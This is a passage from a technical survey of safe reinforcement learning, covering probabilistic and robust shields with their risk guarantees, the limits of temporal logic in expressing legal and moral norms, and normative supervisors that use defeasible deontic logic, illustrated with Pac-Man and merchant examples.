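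Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly, so they approach one step by step. The offline construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of the agent's preferred choices. It tentatively permits each choice in turn and calculates the highest risk of any policy the loosened shield would allow. The choice stays permitted only if that risk is within the limit.

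The order of the log affects which choices are permitted. If "go in the left room" comes first, the construction permits it and later rejects "go in the right room". An unimportant choice early in the log can therefore use up the allowed risk and leave too little for a more useful one.

The online construction needs no log. It records the choices the agent proposes during an episode and considers whether to permit them in the next one, so the shield always blocks a new risky choice the first time. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe, even though each version is safe on its own. In the coin-toss example, the shield could permit going in whichever room the robot had entered, and the total risk would be 1.

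### How the new shields performed

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. The MDPs had between 15 and about 87,000 states. The following results are for agents that ignored safety, with a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the risk, followed by the share of actions that the shield allowed:

| Task | No shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
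|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 94% | 12.5%; 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; about 100% | 6.2%; 87% | 9.7%; 91% |
| Smaller drone task | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; about 100% | 16.0%; 54% | 20.0%; 66% |
| Larger drone task | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% | 20.0%; 74% |

The δ-shield broke the limit in two of the four tasks. In the larger drone task, it stayed within the limit, though without a guarantee, and allowed more actions than the new shields. The online shield allowed nearly as many actions as the offline one in three of the tasks. The pessimistic shield was too conservative, and the optimistic shield offered no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

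Whether a shield needed to remember the history depended on the task. Heck and colleagues also tried a shield that decides only by the current state. It allowed 92% of actions in power management but only 24% in the smaller drone task, where the full offline shield allowed 66%.

The offline shields usually came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps. The online shields handled at least 700 decisions per second in every task, compared with at least 2,200 for the classical shield. The added memory stayed below 500 megabytes. All these shields require an MDP with exactly known probabilities.

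### Shields that track a risk budget

A different approach is to have the agent declare in advance how it will divide the permitted risk among possible futures. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a risk budget to every state of the MDP. At the start, the budget equals the limit p. At each step, the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and also assigns a budget to every state that might come next. Its choice must meet two conditions:

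- The average of the next budgets, weighted by their probabilities, is at most the current budget.
- Each next budget is at least as large as the minimal risk of that state.

A bad state has a minimal risk of 1, so its budget must be 1. The average budget never rises above its starting value p. If a run stops as soon as it reaches a bad state, the probability of reaching one is therefore at most p, however long the run lasts.

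In the coin-toss example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the toss, it can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which lets it follow policy A, or the reverse, which lets it follow policy B. Policy C would need a budget of 1 in both rooms. The shield forbids this because the average would be 1, which exceeds the starting budget of 0.5.

In the example with the halls, the robot starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first short cut, it must reserve 0.1 for the chance of being wrecked, which leaves a budget of at most 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 for the second hall. The second short cut requires 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the robot takes the first detour, it keeps its full budget and the shield allows the second short cut.

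If the shield uses the exact minimal risk, the best policy under it earns as much reward as the best safe policy. In practice, the program computes an upper bound on this risk, because an underestimate could undermine the guarantee. As the bound approaches the exact value, the best shielded policy's reward approaches that of the best safe policy, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

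The agent has to learn about budgets as well as actions, which can slow training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their method with ordinary PPO and with two learning algorithms designed to stay within a limit without a shield. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than the two alternatives in every task. It learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO in most tasks and much more slowly in two bridge-crossing tasks, where the direct route led through lava. The largest test was a Pac-Man game whose safety model had more than 100,000 states. The method requires knowing the probabilities relevant to safety.

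### Robust shields with learned probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove this requirement by using a robust MDP, which has a set of possible probability distributions for each state and action instead of a single one. The shield uses the same budgets as before, but it treats the choice of distribution as an adversary's move, so the first condition must hold for the worst distribution in the set.

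To build the sets, a simulator samples each action in each state many times and counts how often each next state follows. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, turns these counts into a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. If there are K transitions and each interval misses the true value with probability at most τ, then all the intervals contain the true values with probability at least 1 − Kτ.

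For example, an overall confidence of 95% with 100 transitions requires τ = 0.0005. If an action has caused no crash in 1,000 trials, the upper limit for its crash probability is then

1 − (0.0005/2)^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0083.

Based on the samples alone, ten such actions in a row could therefore carry a risk of about 8%. If the task requires all ten and the limit is 5%, no shield can be computed, even if the action is harmless. With 10,000 trials per action, the possible risk would be below 1%.

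Samples alone also cannot prove that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the engineers know either which transitions exist or a minimum probability for every existing transition.

The first of two theorems about the robust shield is that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy that follows its rules is safe for all distributions in the sets. If the sets contain the true probabilities, such a policy is also safe in the real environment.

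The second theorem is that the shield is approximately optimal. For every safe policy, some policy that follows the shield's rules earns almost as much reward, whichever distributions the adversary picks. If e is the largest error in the computed minimal risk and b is the computed value for the initial state, the possible loss depends on

ε = e / (e + p − b).

If total rewards lie between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bε. For example, e = 0.001 and p − b = 0.04 give ε ≈ 0.024, so with total rewards between −1 and 1, the loss is at most about 0.05. Calculating the minimal risk exactly removes the loss. If the shield uses an abstraction, the theorem also requires each abstract history to correspond to only one real history.

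These results concern the robust MDP. Its best safe policy may be more cautious than the best safe policy in the real environment, but the gap shrinks as more samples narrow the intervals.

In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, with an overall confidence of 95%. The robust shields met the required safety level in all tasks where they could be computed, and as the number of samples grew, their rewards approached those of a shield with full knowledge. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left too much uncertainty to compute a robust shield. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit with small and medium samples.

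Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes. An agent with a true risk of 5% per episode would complete all 15 without harm about 46% of the time, so these tests alone cannot confirm a strict limit, and the proof is stronger evidence for the robust shield.

### Why this does not contradict the impossibility result

The 2026 paper describes its shield as admitting all and only the safe policies, which sounds like the combination that Heck and colleagues prove impossible. An ordinary MDP is a robust MDP with one distribution in each set, so both results apply to the coin-toss example, and the robust setting does not explain the apparent conflict.

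The two papers define a shield differently. For Heck and colleagues, a shield receives the history and the agent's next choice of action. For Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent must also submit its budget assignments, which the shield tracks. With this extra information, the impossibility proof fails because its steps 2 and 3 cannot both hold. Policy C can enter a room only if it has assigned that room a budget of 1. It must assign budgets to both rooms before the coin toss, and the shield does not permit it to assign a budget of 1 to both rooms.

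The papers also differ in what it means for a shield to admit a policy. Heck and colleagues require the shield to leave the original policy unchanged. The optimality theorem for the robust shield requires only that some policy, with suitable budgets that still have to be found, earns at least as much reward, apart from a small loss ε.

If an engineer fixes the budgets in advance, assigning x to the left room and 1 − x to the right, the robot can go with probability at most x on the left and at most 1 − x on the right. This is one of the saturated shields described above, so a fixed assignment produces a shield in the sense of Heck and colleagues, which is safe but excludes some safe policies. Letting the agent choose x makes all the safe policies available.

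However, the shield no longer works with every policy as it stands. A finished neural network that outputs only actions does not provide budgets. An engineer could calculate them from the network's own risk in every state, but would have to analyse how the network behaves everywhere, which classical shields do not require. Heck and colleagues likewise describe the 2025 method as training policies that account for their own safety budget.

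### What a stated limit means in practice

The number attached to a probabilistic shield can have very different meanings:

| Shield | What the number limits | Period covered | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-shield | Risk of an action relative to the safest action | The next ten steps in the tests of Jansen and colleagues | The current state |
| Saturated shield and its offline and online approximations | Probability of reaching a bad state | The whole run | The initial state |
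| Budget-based shield | Probability of reaching a bad state | The whole run | The initial state |

A δ-shield compares each action's risk with that of the safest action, so δ is not itself a probability of harm. If the safest action has a risk of 40%, a shield with δ = 0.5 also allows an action with a risk of 80%. The online shields of Könighofer and colleagues make a similar comparison. A fixed limit such as 1% can also apply to each action separately, as in the lava test of Pranger and Könighofer, and the allowed risks can then add up, as with the short cuts.

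The other shields limit the risk of a whole run, but a system may run many times. With a limit of 1% per run, the chance of at least one accident in 100 independent runs can be as high as 63%. In the bridge-crossing tests from 2025, the limit was 1% and training lasted 200,000 steps, with at most 600 steps per episode. The agent therefore went through at least 333 episodes, and the guarantee would have allowed about three falls into the lava.

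If a motor in a system that runs indefinitely has an unavoidable failure risk of 0.01% per hour, it has about a 63% chance of failing within 10,000 hours and will almost certainly fail eventually. Jansen and colleagues chose a limited horizon partly for this reason. An engineer can instead state the period in the specification, for example "no crash within the next 100 hours", but the guarantee then ends after 100 hours.

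When a robust shield relies on learned probabilities, its limit on the probability of harm holds only with a certain confidence. With a limit of 1% and a confidence of 95%, there is a chance of up to 5% that the learned sets are wrong and the limit does not hold. The guaranteed upper bound on the probability of harm in a single run is therefore about 6%.

Finally, the limit applies from the initial state, not from every state the agent may reach later. In the coin-toss example, policy A meets the limit of 0.5, but harm is certain once the robot is in the left room. A similar problem can arise when the starting state is random. If one of 100 equally likely starting states always leads to harm and the other 99 never do, the average probability of harm is 1%, which meets a 1% limit. If every starting state needs the same protection, engineers have to set and check the limit for each one separately.

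## What norms require that temporal logic does not easily express

A shield can enforce a rule only if someone can write the rule as a formula. "Never hit a building" is easy to translate, but laws and moral rules also have exceptions, grant permissions, conflict with one another and prescribe what people should do after breaking them. Researchers disagree about how much of this linear temporal logic can express. Governatori (2014) makes the best-known argument against using it for norms in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*. He points out that an agent can violate an obligation, unlike other constraints, without making the description of the system contradictory.

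### Two ways to represent a norm

Deontic logicians write O(p | q) for "p is obligatory when q holds". In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni distinguish two ways LTL might represent such a norm. An explicit representation would be an LTL operator that stands for the obligation itself. An implicit representation, which they call a compliance specification, is a formula true of exactly those runs that never violate the norm. For O(p | q), this formula is G(q → p).

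They prove by contradiction that an explicit representation is impossible:

1. Suppose an LTL formula φ stands for O(p | q) and is true of a run exactly when the run complies.
2. Take any run that complies. Then φ is true of it.
3. The negation ¬φ must stand for "p is not obligatory when q holds", which is a permission to omit p.
4. No run can violate a permission, so the same run complies with this one too, and ¬φ must also be true of it.
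5. But φ and ¬φ cannot both be true of the same run.

The proof depends on the difference between truth and compliance. A norm and its denial cannot both be in force, but a single run can comply with both. Deontic logic therefore cannot be translated into LTL symbol by symbol. This result doesn't limit the behaviour that LTL can require, and a shield needs only a specification of what counts as compliance.

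### Exceptions and priorities

For a 50 km/h limit within a city, the compliance specification is G(city → ¬fast). An engineer cannot add the exemption for ambulances on emergency calls as another formula, because additional formulas can only rule out more runs. The engineer has to rewrite the original:

G((city ∧ ¬emergency) → ¬fast).

Priorities work the same way. If O(p | q) takes priority over O(¬p | r), the engineer can write G(q → p) and G((r ∧ ¬q) → ¬p), so that the weaker norm does not apply when q holds. In defeasible deontic logic, the engineer adds the exemption or priority to the norm base separately, and the proof rules determine which norm prevails.

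Neufeld and colleagues automate the rewriting of norms into temporal logic. Their algorithm gives a theorem prover the norm base and each combination of labels a state could have. If the prover derives an obligation but cannot derive that the agent fulfils it, the combination is a violation. The resulting formula excludes all violations at every step. In an example from *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023), one norm requires saving electricity when a room is empty, and a constitutive norm counts having the lights off as saving electricity. Of the four combinations of "on" and "empty", only the one where both are true is a violation, so the algorithm produces G ¬(on ∧ empty).

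The printed version of this formula mishandles exceptions because it lists only the labels that are true in a violation and omits those that are false. In the speed-limit example, the algorithm would correctly identify "city, fast, no emergency" as a violation, but the formula would be G ¬(city ∧ fast), which also forbids ambulances from speeding. Including the false labels solves the problem.

The number of combinations doubles with every label, so 20 labels require more than a million checks, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training.

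Norms about actions cause more trouble, because the method describes an action only by the change of state it produces. Neufeld and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a merchant crosses a forest to a market and earns rewards for extracting and collecting wood and ore. The merchant must be environmentally friendly, and picking up wood counts as deforestation, but a permission allows it if the merchant has no wood yet. The compiled formula is equivalent to

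G((at_wood ∧ has_wood) → ¬X at_collected).

Under this formula, the merchant arrives at the market with one piece of wood, as intended. In a stricter version, cutting down a tree also counts as deforestation, and the formula describes cutting as being at a tree and then at wood. But walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell with loose wood fits the same description, so the formula would forbid a merchant carrying wood from taking that step.

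Temporal logic itself does not cause this problem. The safety automata of Alshiekh and colleagues read the agent's action along with each label, so they can distinguish walking from cutting. But the compiled formula would still leave out both deforestation and the duty to be environmentally friendly, and Neufeld objects that this hides the reasons for the restriction.

### Explicit permissions

Governatori's argument uses a fictional Privacy Act modelled on Australian law:

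- Collecting personal information is forbidden unless a court order authorises it.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it makes up for collecting it illegally. But the company never had permission to collect the personal information, so collecting the medical information was also illegal, and nothing has made up for that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed.

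Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. Governatori translates the prohibition of A as G ¬A. Weak permission, meaning the absence of a prohibition, is then ¬G ¬A, which is equivalent to F A. The rule about medical information becomes two formulas, G ¬A → G ¬D and F A → F D. Both are true of the company's run, because the company collected both personal and medical information. The encoding therefore treats the illegal collection of personal information as if it were a permission, and wrongly classifies the company as compliant.

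Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that "A is permitted" does not mean "A will eventually happen". They avoid translating permissions and classify the runs directly. In slightly simplified form, their formulas are:

| Class of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) |
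| Violating | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))) |

Every run belongs to exactly one class, and the company's run is violating.

Governatori had already conceded that his example shows a failure of one formalisation, not of LTL itself. He adds that the same paradox arises in standard deontic logic, the first formal system of this kind. He objects to classifying runs because people must first work out which runs are legal, so the legal reasoning happens outside the logic.

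This objection matters most when the law changes. In the three formulas, collecting medical information depends directly on a court order rather than on the permission to collect personal information. If parliament also allowed the collection of personal information with the person's consent, a deontic norm base would need one new rule, and the permission to collect medical information would follow. In LTL, someone would have to replace C with "court order or consent" in all three formulas. A shield would then enforce the same behaviour as the deontic rules require.

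The duty to destroy the information, F B, is a liveness property, which a shield alone cannot enforce. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would set a time limit, such as the next step, and a shield could enforce that.

### Conflicts between norms

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, discuss Plato's dilemma, in which a parent has agreed to meet a friend for dinner but must help a child in an emergency. The obvious encoding is

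G(promise → dinner) ∧ G(emergency → help).

If a parent cannot both keep a promise and respond to an emergency, no run in which both arise at the same step satisfies a formula that requires both. The specification is therefore unrealisable if the environment can produce this situation. Standard deontic logic has a worse problem, because two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory.

An engineer who foresees the conflict can give the emergency priority by changing the first condition to "promise ∧ ¬emergency". But sometimes every available action violates some norm, and the agent still has to choose. As Neufeld points out, an LTL formula classifies a run only as compliant or non-compliant, so it does not distinguish a run that breaks one minor norm from one that breaks five important ones.

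### Contrary-to-duty obligations

In Forrester's 1984 "gentle murder" case, one norm forbids killing and another requires anyone who does kill to do so gently. Standard deontic logic cannot represent these norms together, because it makes whatever an obligatory act entails obligatory too. Killing gently entails killing, so a murderer would have a duty to kill, which contradicts the first norm.

In LTL, the two norms might become

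G ¬kill ∧ G(kill → gentle).

This formula is consistent, but its second half has no effect, because a run without killing satisfies G(kill → gentle) automatically. Neufeld and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also consider weak compliance, which accepts a violation if the agent then fulfils the contrary-to-duty obligation. Under weak compliance, the prohibition on killing has no effect and only G(kill → gentle) remains, so an agent could kill any number of times, provided it did so gently.

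| What the agent does | G ¬kill | G(kill → gentle) | Intended ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not kill | True | True | Best |
| Kills gently | False | True | Second best |
| Kills cruelly | False | False | Worst |

Each formula separates the outcomes at a different point. Together they contain enough information for the ranking, but joining them with "and" discards it.

In the merchant game, a pacifist merchant must avoid dangerous areas, and if it enters one, it must negotiate by handing its goods to the bandits. Full compliance requires G ¬at_danger, which keeps the merchant near home because every route to the market passes through danger. Weak compliance allows it to enter danger whenever it gives up its goods, so its most rewarding path goes through both dangerous areas, including one it could have avoided. With the normative supervisor, the merchant entered danger only where it had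 to, as Neufeld and colleagues wanted.

This result is less favourable to the supervisor than it seems. The supervisor checks only the next move, which is presumably why it let the merchant leave home and reach a position where every move was dangerous. A longer lookahead would have shown that staying home complied with both norms. The norms alone do not establish that reaching the market justifies one dangerous crossing.

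### What a formula loses after a violation

Governatori's argument also has a more general form, which Neufeld and colleagues use in their 2022 article on enforcing ethical goals. An obligation is violated when O(p) ∧ ¬p holds, meaning that p is obligatory but false. A contrary-to-duty obligation O(q) should come into force under this condition. If G p stands for O(p), the condition becomes G p ∧ ¬p, which can never be true because G p requires p to hold at the present step, so O(q) would never come into force.

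An engineer can avoid the contradiction by describing the circumstances of the violation. If p is obligatory when r holds, G((r ∧ ¬p) → q) requires q exactly when the agent breaks that obligation. The same approach handles Governatori's case, in which a company should have to destroy information only if it collected the information illegally. LTL can therefore require the right response to a violation, but this approach may lose three other things.

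The first is whether the original obligation still holds after it is violated. After one killing, G ¬kill is false of the whole run, and its safety automaton stays in the error state whatever the agent does next. In deontic logic, the prohibition can remain in force, so a second killing is a new violation. Engineers can represent this by recording violations of each norm separately at every step. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes an earlier logic that labels each violation with the number of the violated norm, which is enough to handle some contrary-to-duty obligations. Later work applied a similar approach to CTL*, a temporal logic that can also describe alternative futures.

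The second requirement is a preference for compliance over compensation. LTL can distinguish the two, as the formulas of Alechina and colleagues do, but it cannot rank them. Weak compliance may be acceptable under the Privacy Act, because the law accepts the compensation, but it is not acceptable in the murder case. A formula also cannot simply allow killing when it is unavoidable, because a run records what the agent did and not what else it could have done. Someone would have to compute a label such as "every available action kills" from a model of the environment.

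A deontic logic can derive a duty, such as "the agent must now act gently", from the facts and the norm base, and that duty can then trigger other norms or help explain a decision. LTL does not derive duties in this way. Suppose a norm requires anyone with a duty to report an accident to stay at the scene. In LTL, an engineer has to replace "has a duty to report" with all the circumstances that create the duty. This preserves the behaviour but becomes laborious when many norms depend on one another.

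For controlling an agent, the most serious limitation of temporal logic is that it lacks a ranking of violations. Separate labels can track repeated violations, and longer formulas can replace derived duties, but choosing the lesser violation requires comparing formulas.

### Methods that rank violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz made such a comparison in 2018 by giving each LTL norm its own weight. According to Neufeld, their method translates every norm into a separate automaton and penalizes the agent for suspending a norm. If the penalty is 1 for missing dinner and 10 for failing to help the child, the agent minimizes its penalty by helping. The method requires complete knowledge of the environment's transition probabilities.

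Neufeld says that this technique would not accommodate contrary-to-duty obligations. Penalties can still produce the right ranking if each violation has its own formula. If killing carries a penalty of 100 and killing cruelly adds another 10, the total penalty is 0 for not killing, 100 for killing without cruelty and 110 for killing cruelly. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalise violations during training and report success with contrary-to-duty obligations and exceptions. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, also use a separate temporal formula for each norm. They maintain, however, that a single LTL specification cannot handle conflicts or contrary-to-duty obligations.

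Hatschka and colleagues rank violations with answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of conclusions that satisfy a list of logical rules. They express norms as weak constraints, which the solver may violate, and give each one a level and a weight. The solver first minimises the total weight of violated constraints at the highest level, then uses lower levels to break ties. In Plato's dilemma, helping the child is at level 3 and meeting the friend is at level 2, so the parent helps the child. Weights allow trade-offs within a level. For example, three minor obligations of weight 1 together balance one major obligation of weight 3.

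Another of their examples distinguishes a contrary-to-duty obligation from an exception. A cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. Treating the rule about white fences as an exception would make a white fence fully acceptable, when it is only better than a fence of another colour. The rule about cottages by the sea is a real exception because it lifts the ban, so a fence there can be any colour.

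The encoding never represents a broken obligation as still in force, because its rules exclude every solution in which an action is obligatory but the agent does not take it. When the agent cannot fulfil an obligation, the solver leaves it out of the solution and incurs a penalty. This suggests that an agent can respond sensibly to violations without representing O(p) ∧ ¬p, as long as it has a ranking.

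Hatschka and colleagues also replaced the supervisor's original theorem prover with their solver and ran 1,000 games of Pac-Man for each set of norms. When the norms forbade eating either ghost, Pac-Man ate an average of 0.031 ghosts per game, compared with 0.043 with the original supervisor. The average running time fell from about 10 seconds to below 7. When the norms allowed Pac-Man to eat the orange ghost, it won 90.6% of its games, compared with 94.0% with the original supervisor, probably because it chose to lose rather than eat the forbidden blue ghost.

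Even with the new solver, the supervisor does not plan ahead. Hatschka and colleagues give the example of an obligation to see to it that a child stays dry, which may require keeping the child indoors before it rains. They consider temporal extensions of answer set programming more suitable for such obligations.

### Rules that change during operation

Engineers can edit a supervisor's norm base while the agent runs, but they have to recompute a shield when its specification changes. Neufeld notes that if they compiled the shield's formula from norms, they must also rerun the computationally demanding compilation algorithms.

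*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that reduces this delay when engineers can list the possible requirements in advance. Each requirement has the form "never leave this set of safe states", and any combination may apply at a given time. Ten requirements allow 1,024 combinations, but the method computes only ten shields beforehand, one per requirement.

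When a combination of requirements takes effect, the software first allows only the actions that all the relevant shields allow. This may leave no action in some states, for example where one shield requires a robot to turn left and another requires it to turn right. The software removes such states with the same kind of elimination that computes a winning region. The result is the most permissive shield for the combined requirements, relative to the finite model of the environment.

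In tests with a robot that discovered obstacles as it moved, the preparation took a few minutes. Updates took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, and recomputing the shield from scratch took up to five times as long.

A new requirement may come into force when an agent can no longer satisfy it. Corsi and colleagues prevent this in their robot navigation task by treating everything beyond the range of the robot's sensors as unsafe. The robot keeps its old shield, which confines it to the area it has observed, until the new shield covers its current position. This works because the obstacles do not move. A sudden change in the law could still leave an agent in a position from which every action leads to a violation.

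Dynamic shields also remain less flexible than a norm base. They can enforce only the requirements that engineers have listed, and combining requirements can only restrict the agent further. To add an exception, engineers must already have prepared a second version of the requirement that includes the exception, so that they can switch to it. With a norm base, they can add the exception as a new rule.

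### Compiling norms into a shield that looks ahead

The compilation algorithm of Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni could connect normative supervisors with shields. The norms would still be written in defeasible deontic logic, and the algorithm would translate them into LTL safety formulas. A synthesis tool would then compute a shield from those formulas and an abstraction of the environment. Such a shield could keep Pac-Man out of the corridor between two edible ghosts.

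Neufeld and colleagues did not build this shield, because the tool they had in mind was still under development. Instead, they picked by hand the best paths that satisfied the formulas. Their merchant results therefore show what the formulas permit, but not how a shield would perform or how long it would take to compute.

The safety game would also need to change to handle contrary-to-duty obligations and unavoidable conflicts, because it usually treats all violations as equally bad. For norms, the designer would have to assign penalties to violations and solve for the strategy with the lowest total penalty. The designer would also have to decide how much weight the penalties get relative to the agent's task, or the merchant would still stay at home.

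Two methods from 2025, one by Adam and Eiter and the other by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, use answer set programming to plan ahead. According to Neufeld and colleagues, both methods search for the smallest change to a trained policy's decisions that makes the policy comply with the norms. Like a shield, both need an abstract model of the environment. They handle only maintenance obligations, which require a condition to hold at every step until a deadline. They do not handle obligations to achieve something once before a deadline.

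## How a normative supervisor decides which actions to allow

A normative supervisor checks the available actions against its norm base before every move. Neufeld and colleagues place it between the module that works out the agent's current state and the policy. Each decision takes four steps:

1. A translator turns the state and the available actions into logical statements.
2. A second translator turns the norm base into rules.
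3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives what is obligatory and what is forbidden.
4. A parser removes the forbidden actions and passes the rest to the policy, which picks the one with the highest estimated return.

In the Pac-Man game, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, the available actions, and whether each ghost is "scared". Ghosts become scared when Pac-Man eats a power pellet, and Pac-Man can eat them only while they are scared. None of the norms involve walls or food, so the translator leaves both out.

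### Rules that can be overridden

The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Its basic statements are simple facts, such as "the ghost is scared", and their negations. An O in front of a statement makes it an obligation. Rules connect these statements, and the arrow in a rule shows how firmly the conclusion follows from the conditions:

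| Kind of rule | Arrow | Effect when the conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | → | The conclusion follows without exception |
| Defeasible rule | ⇒ | The conclusion follows unless there is evidence against it |
| Defeater | ⇝ | Nothing follows, but the rule can block the opposite conclusion |

A C after the arrow marks a constitutive rule, which concludes that something is a fact, and an O marks a regulative rule, which concludes that something is obligatory. Forbidding p means making ¬p obligatory, so prohibitions also use O.

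The superiority relation > determines which of two rules prevails when their conclusions contradict each other. It must be acyclic, so r > s and s > r cannot both hold. A defeasible theory ⟨F, R_O, R_C, >⟩ consists of the facts F, the regulative rules R_O, the constitutive rules R_C and the superiority relation.

The speed limit for cars and ambulances can illustrate the notation:

- limit: city ⇒O ¬fast
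- exempt: emergency ⇝O fast

The first rule forbids an ordinary car to drive fast in the city. For an ambulance on an emergency call, the defeater blocks this conclusion, so the ambulance may drive fast but doesn't have to. To oblige it to drive fast, an engineer could add the rule "duty: emergency ⇒O fast" and the priority duty > limit. Neither addition would have any effect if the speed limit were a strict rule. Neufeld and colleagues therefore write Pac-Man's norms as defeasible rules, in case someone wants to add an exception later.

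### When an obligation counts as proved

SPINdle marks each conclusion with a tag. The tag +∂O p means that the theory proves p to be obligatory, at least defeasibly. A proof consists of an argument for the conclusion, all possible counter-arguments, and a reply to each of them. In a 2023 dissertation, Neufeld gives the full condition. An obligation is proved if it follows from facts and strict rules alone, or if all of the following hold:

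1. Some strict or defeasible rule for O(p) is applicable, which means that the theory proves all its conditions.
2. The opposite obligation, O(¬p), does not follow from facts and strict rules alone.
3. Every rule for O(¬p), including defeaters, either has a condition that the prover refutes or is inferior to an applicable strict or defeasible rule for O(p).

For the symbolic version, let R[p] be the set of regulative rules that conclude p, and R_sd[p] the strict and defeasible rules among them. The tag −ΔO ¬p means that O(¬p) does not follow from facts and strict rules alone. A rule is discarded if the prover refutes one of its conditions. The three conditions are then:

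1. ∃r ∈ R_sd[p] : r is applicable
2. −ΔO ¬p
3. ∀s ∈ R[¬p] : s is discarded, or ∃t ∈ R_sd[p] : t is applicable and t > s

The rule t that answers a counter-argument can differ from the rule r that started the argument. If one applicable rule obliges an action, another forbids it, and neither is superior, both proofs fail at the third condition, so the theory proves neither obligation.

The tag −∂O p means that an exhaustive search for a proof of O(p) has failed. The tag −∂O ¬p therefore means that p is not forbidden, so p is weakly permitted.

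### From "do not eat the ghost" to "do not move north"

The central norm of vegan Pac-Man is a single rule without conditions:

vegan: ⇒O ¬eat

The policy, however, chooses among North, South, East, West and Stop, with no "eat" action, so constitutive norms must specify when a move counts as eating a ghost. Under one of these norms, moving north counts as eating the ghost if the ghost is scared and in "north range". Under another, a ghost is in north range when it is one step away from the cell north of Pac-Man, which is (i, j + 1) if Pac-Man is at (i, j).

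This definition is cautious because the ghosts move too. A ghost one step away from the cell that Pac-Man is about to enter might enter it at the same time or go elsewhere. Neufeld and colleagues treat any move that could reasonably lead to a violation as a violation.

An obvious way to write the first of these norms would be

scared, inNorthRange, North →C eat.

From this rule, SPINdle can derive that Pac-Man eats the ghost if it moves north. But the logic does not run rules backwards, so it cannot combine this one with the ban on eating to derive a ban on moving north. A filter that looks for forbidden moves would let North through. The translator therefore writes the backward step as a rule of its own:

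north: scared, inNorthRange, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬North

In words, if moving north counts as eating the ghost and eating the ghost is forbidden, then moving north is forbidden. This rule expresses a constitutive norm, but it is one of the regulative rules because its conclusion is an obligation. The other four actions have similar rules.

### One decision in full

Suppose Pac-Man is at (2, 3), a scared ghost is at (2, 5), the other ghost is far away, and no walls are nearby. All five actions are available. The first translator produces the facts

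pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5), scared.

The second translator supplies the rules "vegan" and "north" from above and generates a range rule for the current position:

range: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) →C inNorthRange

Moving north would take Pac-Man to (2, 4), which is one step from the ghost. The cells to the south, east and west are each three steps from the ghost, and Pac-Man's own cell is two steps away, so no other range rule applies. SPINdle can now derive the following:

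1. Both conditions of "range" are facts and the rule is strict, so the ghost is in north range.
2. The rule "vegan" has no conditions, so it is applicable. No rule obliges Pac-Man to eat the ghost, so there is no counter-argument. The result is +∂O ¬eat.
3. All three conditions of "north" now hold, and no rule obliges Pac-Man to move north. The result is +∂O ¬North.
4. No applicable rule forbids any other action. The results are −∂O ¬South, −∂O ¬East, −∂O ¬West and −∂O ¬Stop.

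The parser starts with the available actions and removes each action a for which it finds +∂O ¬a. If A(s) is the set of available actions in state s and Th(s, N) is the theory for state s and norm base N, the compliant actions are

A_C(s) = {a ∈ A(s) : Th(s, N) does not prove O(¬a)}.

In this position, the set is {South, East, West, Stop}. The policy then chooses from this set as usual. If its estimated returns were 300 for North, 120 for East and less than 100 for the others, it would move east instead of north. The supervisor never uses these estimates, so it works the same way for good and bad policies.

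Adding the defeater "permit: ⇝O eat" would create an exception that permits Pac-Man to eat this ghost, without changing any existing rule. Step 2 would then fail, because the defeater is an applicable counter-argument and "vegan" is not superior to it. Without O(¬eat), the rule "north" would lack one of its conditions, so North would stay in the set. Adding vegan > permit would restore the ban.

Pac-Man can do only one thing at a time, so a norm that requires one action, such as moving north, must also exclude the other four. Neufeld has the translator generate additional "non-concurrence" rules to do this, which state that performing one action counts as not performing another. Five actions give 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs.

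### When every action is forbidden
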